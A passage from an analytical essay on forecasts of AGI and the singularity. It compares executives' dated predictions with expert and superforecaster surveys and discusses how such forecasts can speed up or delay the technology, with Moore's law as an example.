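| Yudkowsky | 1996 | By 2021 | 25 | The singularity; later withdrawn |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 | Human-level AI |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | A merger of people and machines |
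| Rattner, Intel | 2008 | About 2048 | 40 | Machines surpass human intelligence, as "many people think" |
| Son, SoftBank | 2017 | By 2047 | 30 | The singularity: machines surpass human intelligence |
| Huang, Nvidia | 2024 | About 2029 | 5 | AI does well on every test people can list |
| Son, SoftBank | 2024 | About 2034 | 10 | Superintelligence |
| Musk, xAI | 2024 | By the end of 2025 | 1 | AI more intelligent than any one person |
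| Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | 1–2 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything |
| Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | 2026 | 0 | AI that could build a company briefly worth $1 billion |
| Altman, OpenAI | 2026 | Already begun | 0 | The early part of a gradual takeoff |

Three of the earlier writers fit the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found, in which forecasters tend to place AI about two decades away. The midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years away, Yudkowsky's date was 25 years away, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 24 years away. None of the company heads' forecasts fit this pattern, so it doesn't explain them. Their forecasts began at 30 or 40 years and dropped to ten or fewer after ChatGPT appeared. But these are famous statements, not a random sample, and they leave out the many companies that never named a date.

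Much of the apparent convergence comes from changes in what is being predicted. Rattner spoke of machines surpassing human intelligence, while Huang's 2026 claim would be met by a short-lived business success. Son's two forecasts are a fairer comparison, because he moved his own date 13 years earlier while predicting something at least as ambitious.

The dates given by Good, Yudkowsky and Musk have passed without the predicted event. A defender of Musk could dispute what "more intelligent" means, but Musk himself later claimed only that AI is superhuman "at many things". Amodei's forecast can be judged by the end of 2027. Short-range forecasts like his at least give forecasters the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, whereas Rattner's can't be checked until he is about 99.

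### What surveys of experts expect

Surveys provide a starting estimate that an endorsement can then shift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other specialists, and from superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

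The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misreport in a headline because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These results are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people, but the 20% is a realistic starting point for the Bayesian example. Someone who trusted the panel, and thought a company was as likely to endorse wrong dates as the one in the example, would move from 20% to 25% on hearing it back a date around 2040.

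The latest AI Impacts survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gives an earlier date. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the researchers invited people who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

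AI researchers expect a machine that can do every task about eight years before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI, even though the institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet. Both groups can't be right unless the panel is slow to recognise AGI when it comes. The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. AI Impacts could not fully explain this gap, which is far larger than any shift a reasonable person would make because of an endorsement.

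Both surveys have other weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey, and it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting what machines can do. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute had to correct its first report because of an error involving a question framed this way.

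*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts from its expert panel were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. The experts also disagreed widely, and many gave dates much earlier or later than the median.

Experts have often predicted AI advances too late, so the gap doesn't prove the company heads wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and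 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

Forecasters have done better with some short-range questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on two tests and fairly close on two others. It underestimated progress on a fifth, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. These errors are a reason to move the survey dates somewhat earlier, but they concern particular skills, and nobody knows whether forecasts of AGI's arrival have similar errors.

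The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts both asked about AI's abilities, not about a singularity. The institute's panel came closest, with a question about how much AI will have changed the world by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture), and 11% to level 10, which the institute illustrates with the rise of humans.

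A looser definition of AGI produces a very different answer. In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, without requiring it to beat top professionals in every office job. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. About 26% believed that AI could already improve itself recursively. The sample is small, but it suggests that some researchers agree with Huang, at least about AGI.

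### When a forecast helps to make itself true

Endorsing a date can also affect when the technology arrives. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how shared forecasts attract money, recruits and political support to a technology. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise turns into a requirement. Once enough companies expect a technology, any company that isn't working on it appears to be falling behind, so it starts too.

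Moore's law is the classic case. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry began to publish a roadmap, later an international one, of the transistor sizes factories would need in each coming year. Its tables marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers and university laboratories could see where to direct their work. A company that made chip-printing machines might need several years to develop a new model and would lose money if chipmakers were not ready to use it, while the chipmakers could not proceed without the machine. Each company therefore had a good reason to keep to the schedule as long as it expected the others to.

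This supports Nordmann's view that Moore's law worked partly as a plan. But Armstrong and Sotala asked whether the trend would have survived if history had gone differently, and judged that it depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. If so, competition would have improved chips at a similar rate without a published roadmap. The roadmap may have kept progress regular without making it much faster.

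AI companies' forecasts of a near date could help bring that date forward, because investors who believe them pay for more chips and data centres. The size of the effect depends on how fast spending is already growing. If a milestone depends only on the level of spending, and spending triples every year, a speech that made spending 10% higher than it would otherwise have been would bring the milestone forward by about a month. The speech could have this effect even if the executive giving it didn't believe the forecast. Some of the money that such forecasts attract goes to other industries, though, as when the Vision Fund invested in WeWork, an office-rental company.

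An important difference from Moore's law is that a singularity has no agreed unit of progress, so a supplier can't tell from "2045" what it should deliver in 2028. Under Moore's law, engineers could count the transistors on a chip to see whether they were on schedule, and the next target was never more than a few years away. The electricity and chips for AI are easier to plan in this way, and companies do so years ahead.

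Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money. They call Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example of grind. Shared expectations can attract money for more grind. But if superhuman AI needs an idea that nobody has had, such as a way for models to keep learning after training, more money would pay for more people to look for it, with no guarantee of when they would succeed.

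Forecasting a technology can also delay it. Most of the failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection date from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when disappointed investors and governments cut their funding. A company that promises superhuman machines by 2027 and doesn't deliver them could help cause another. If governments believe the promise, they may instead restrict the research, as some of these forecasters have asked.
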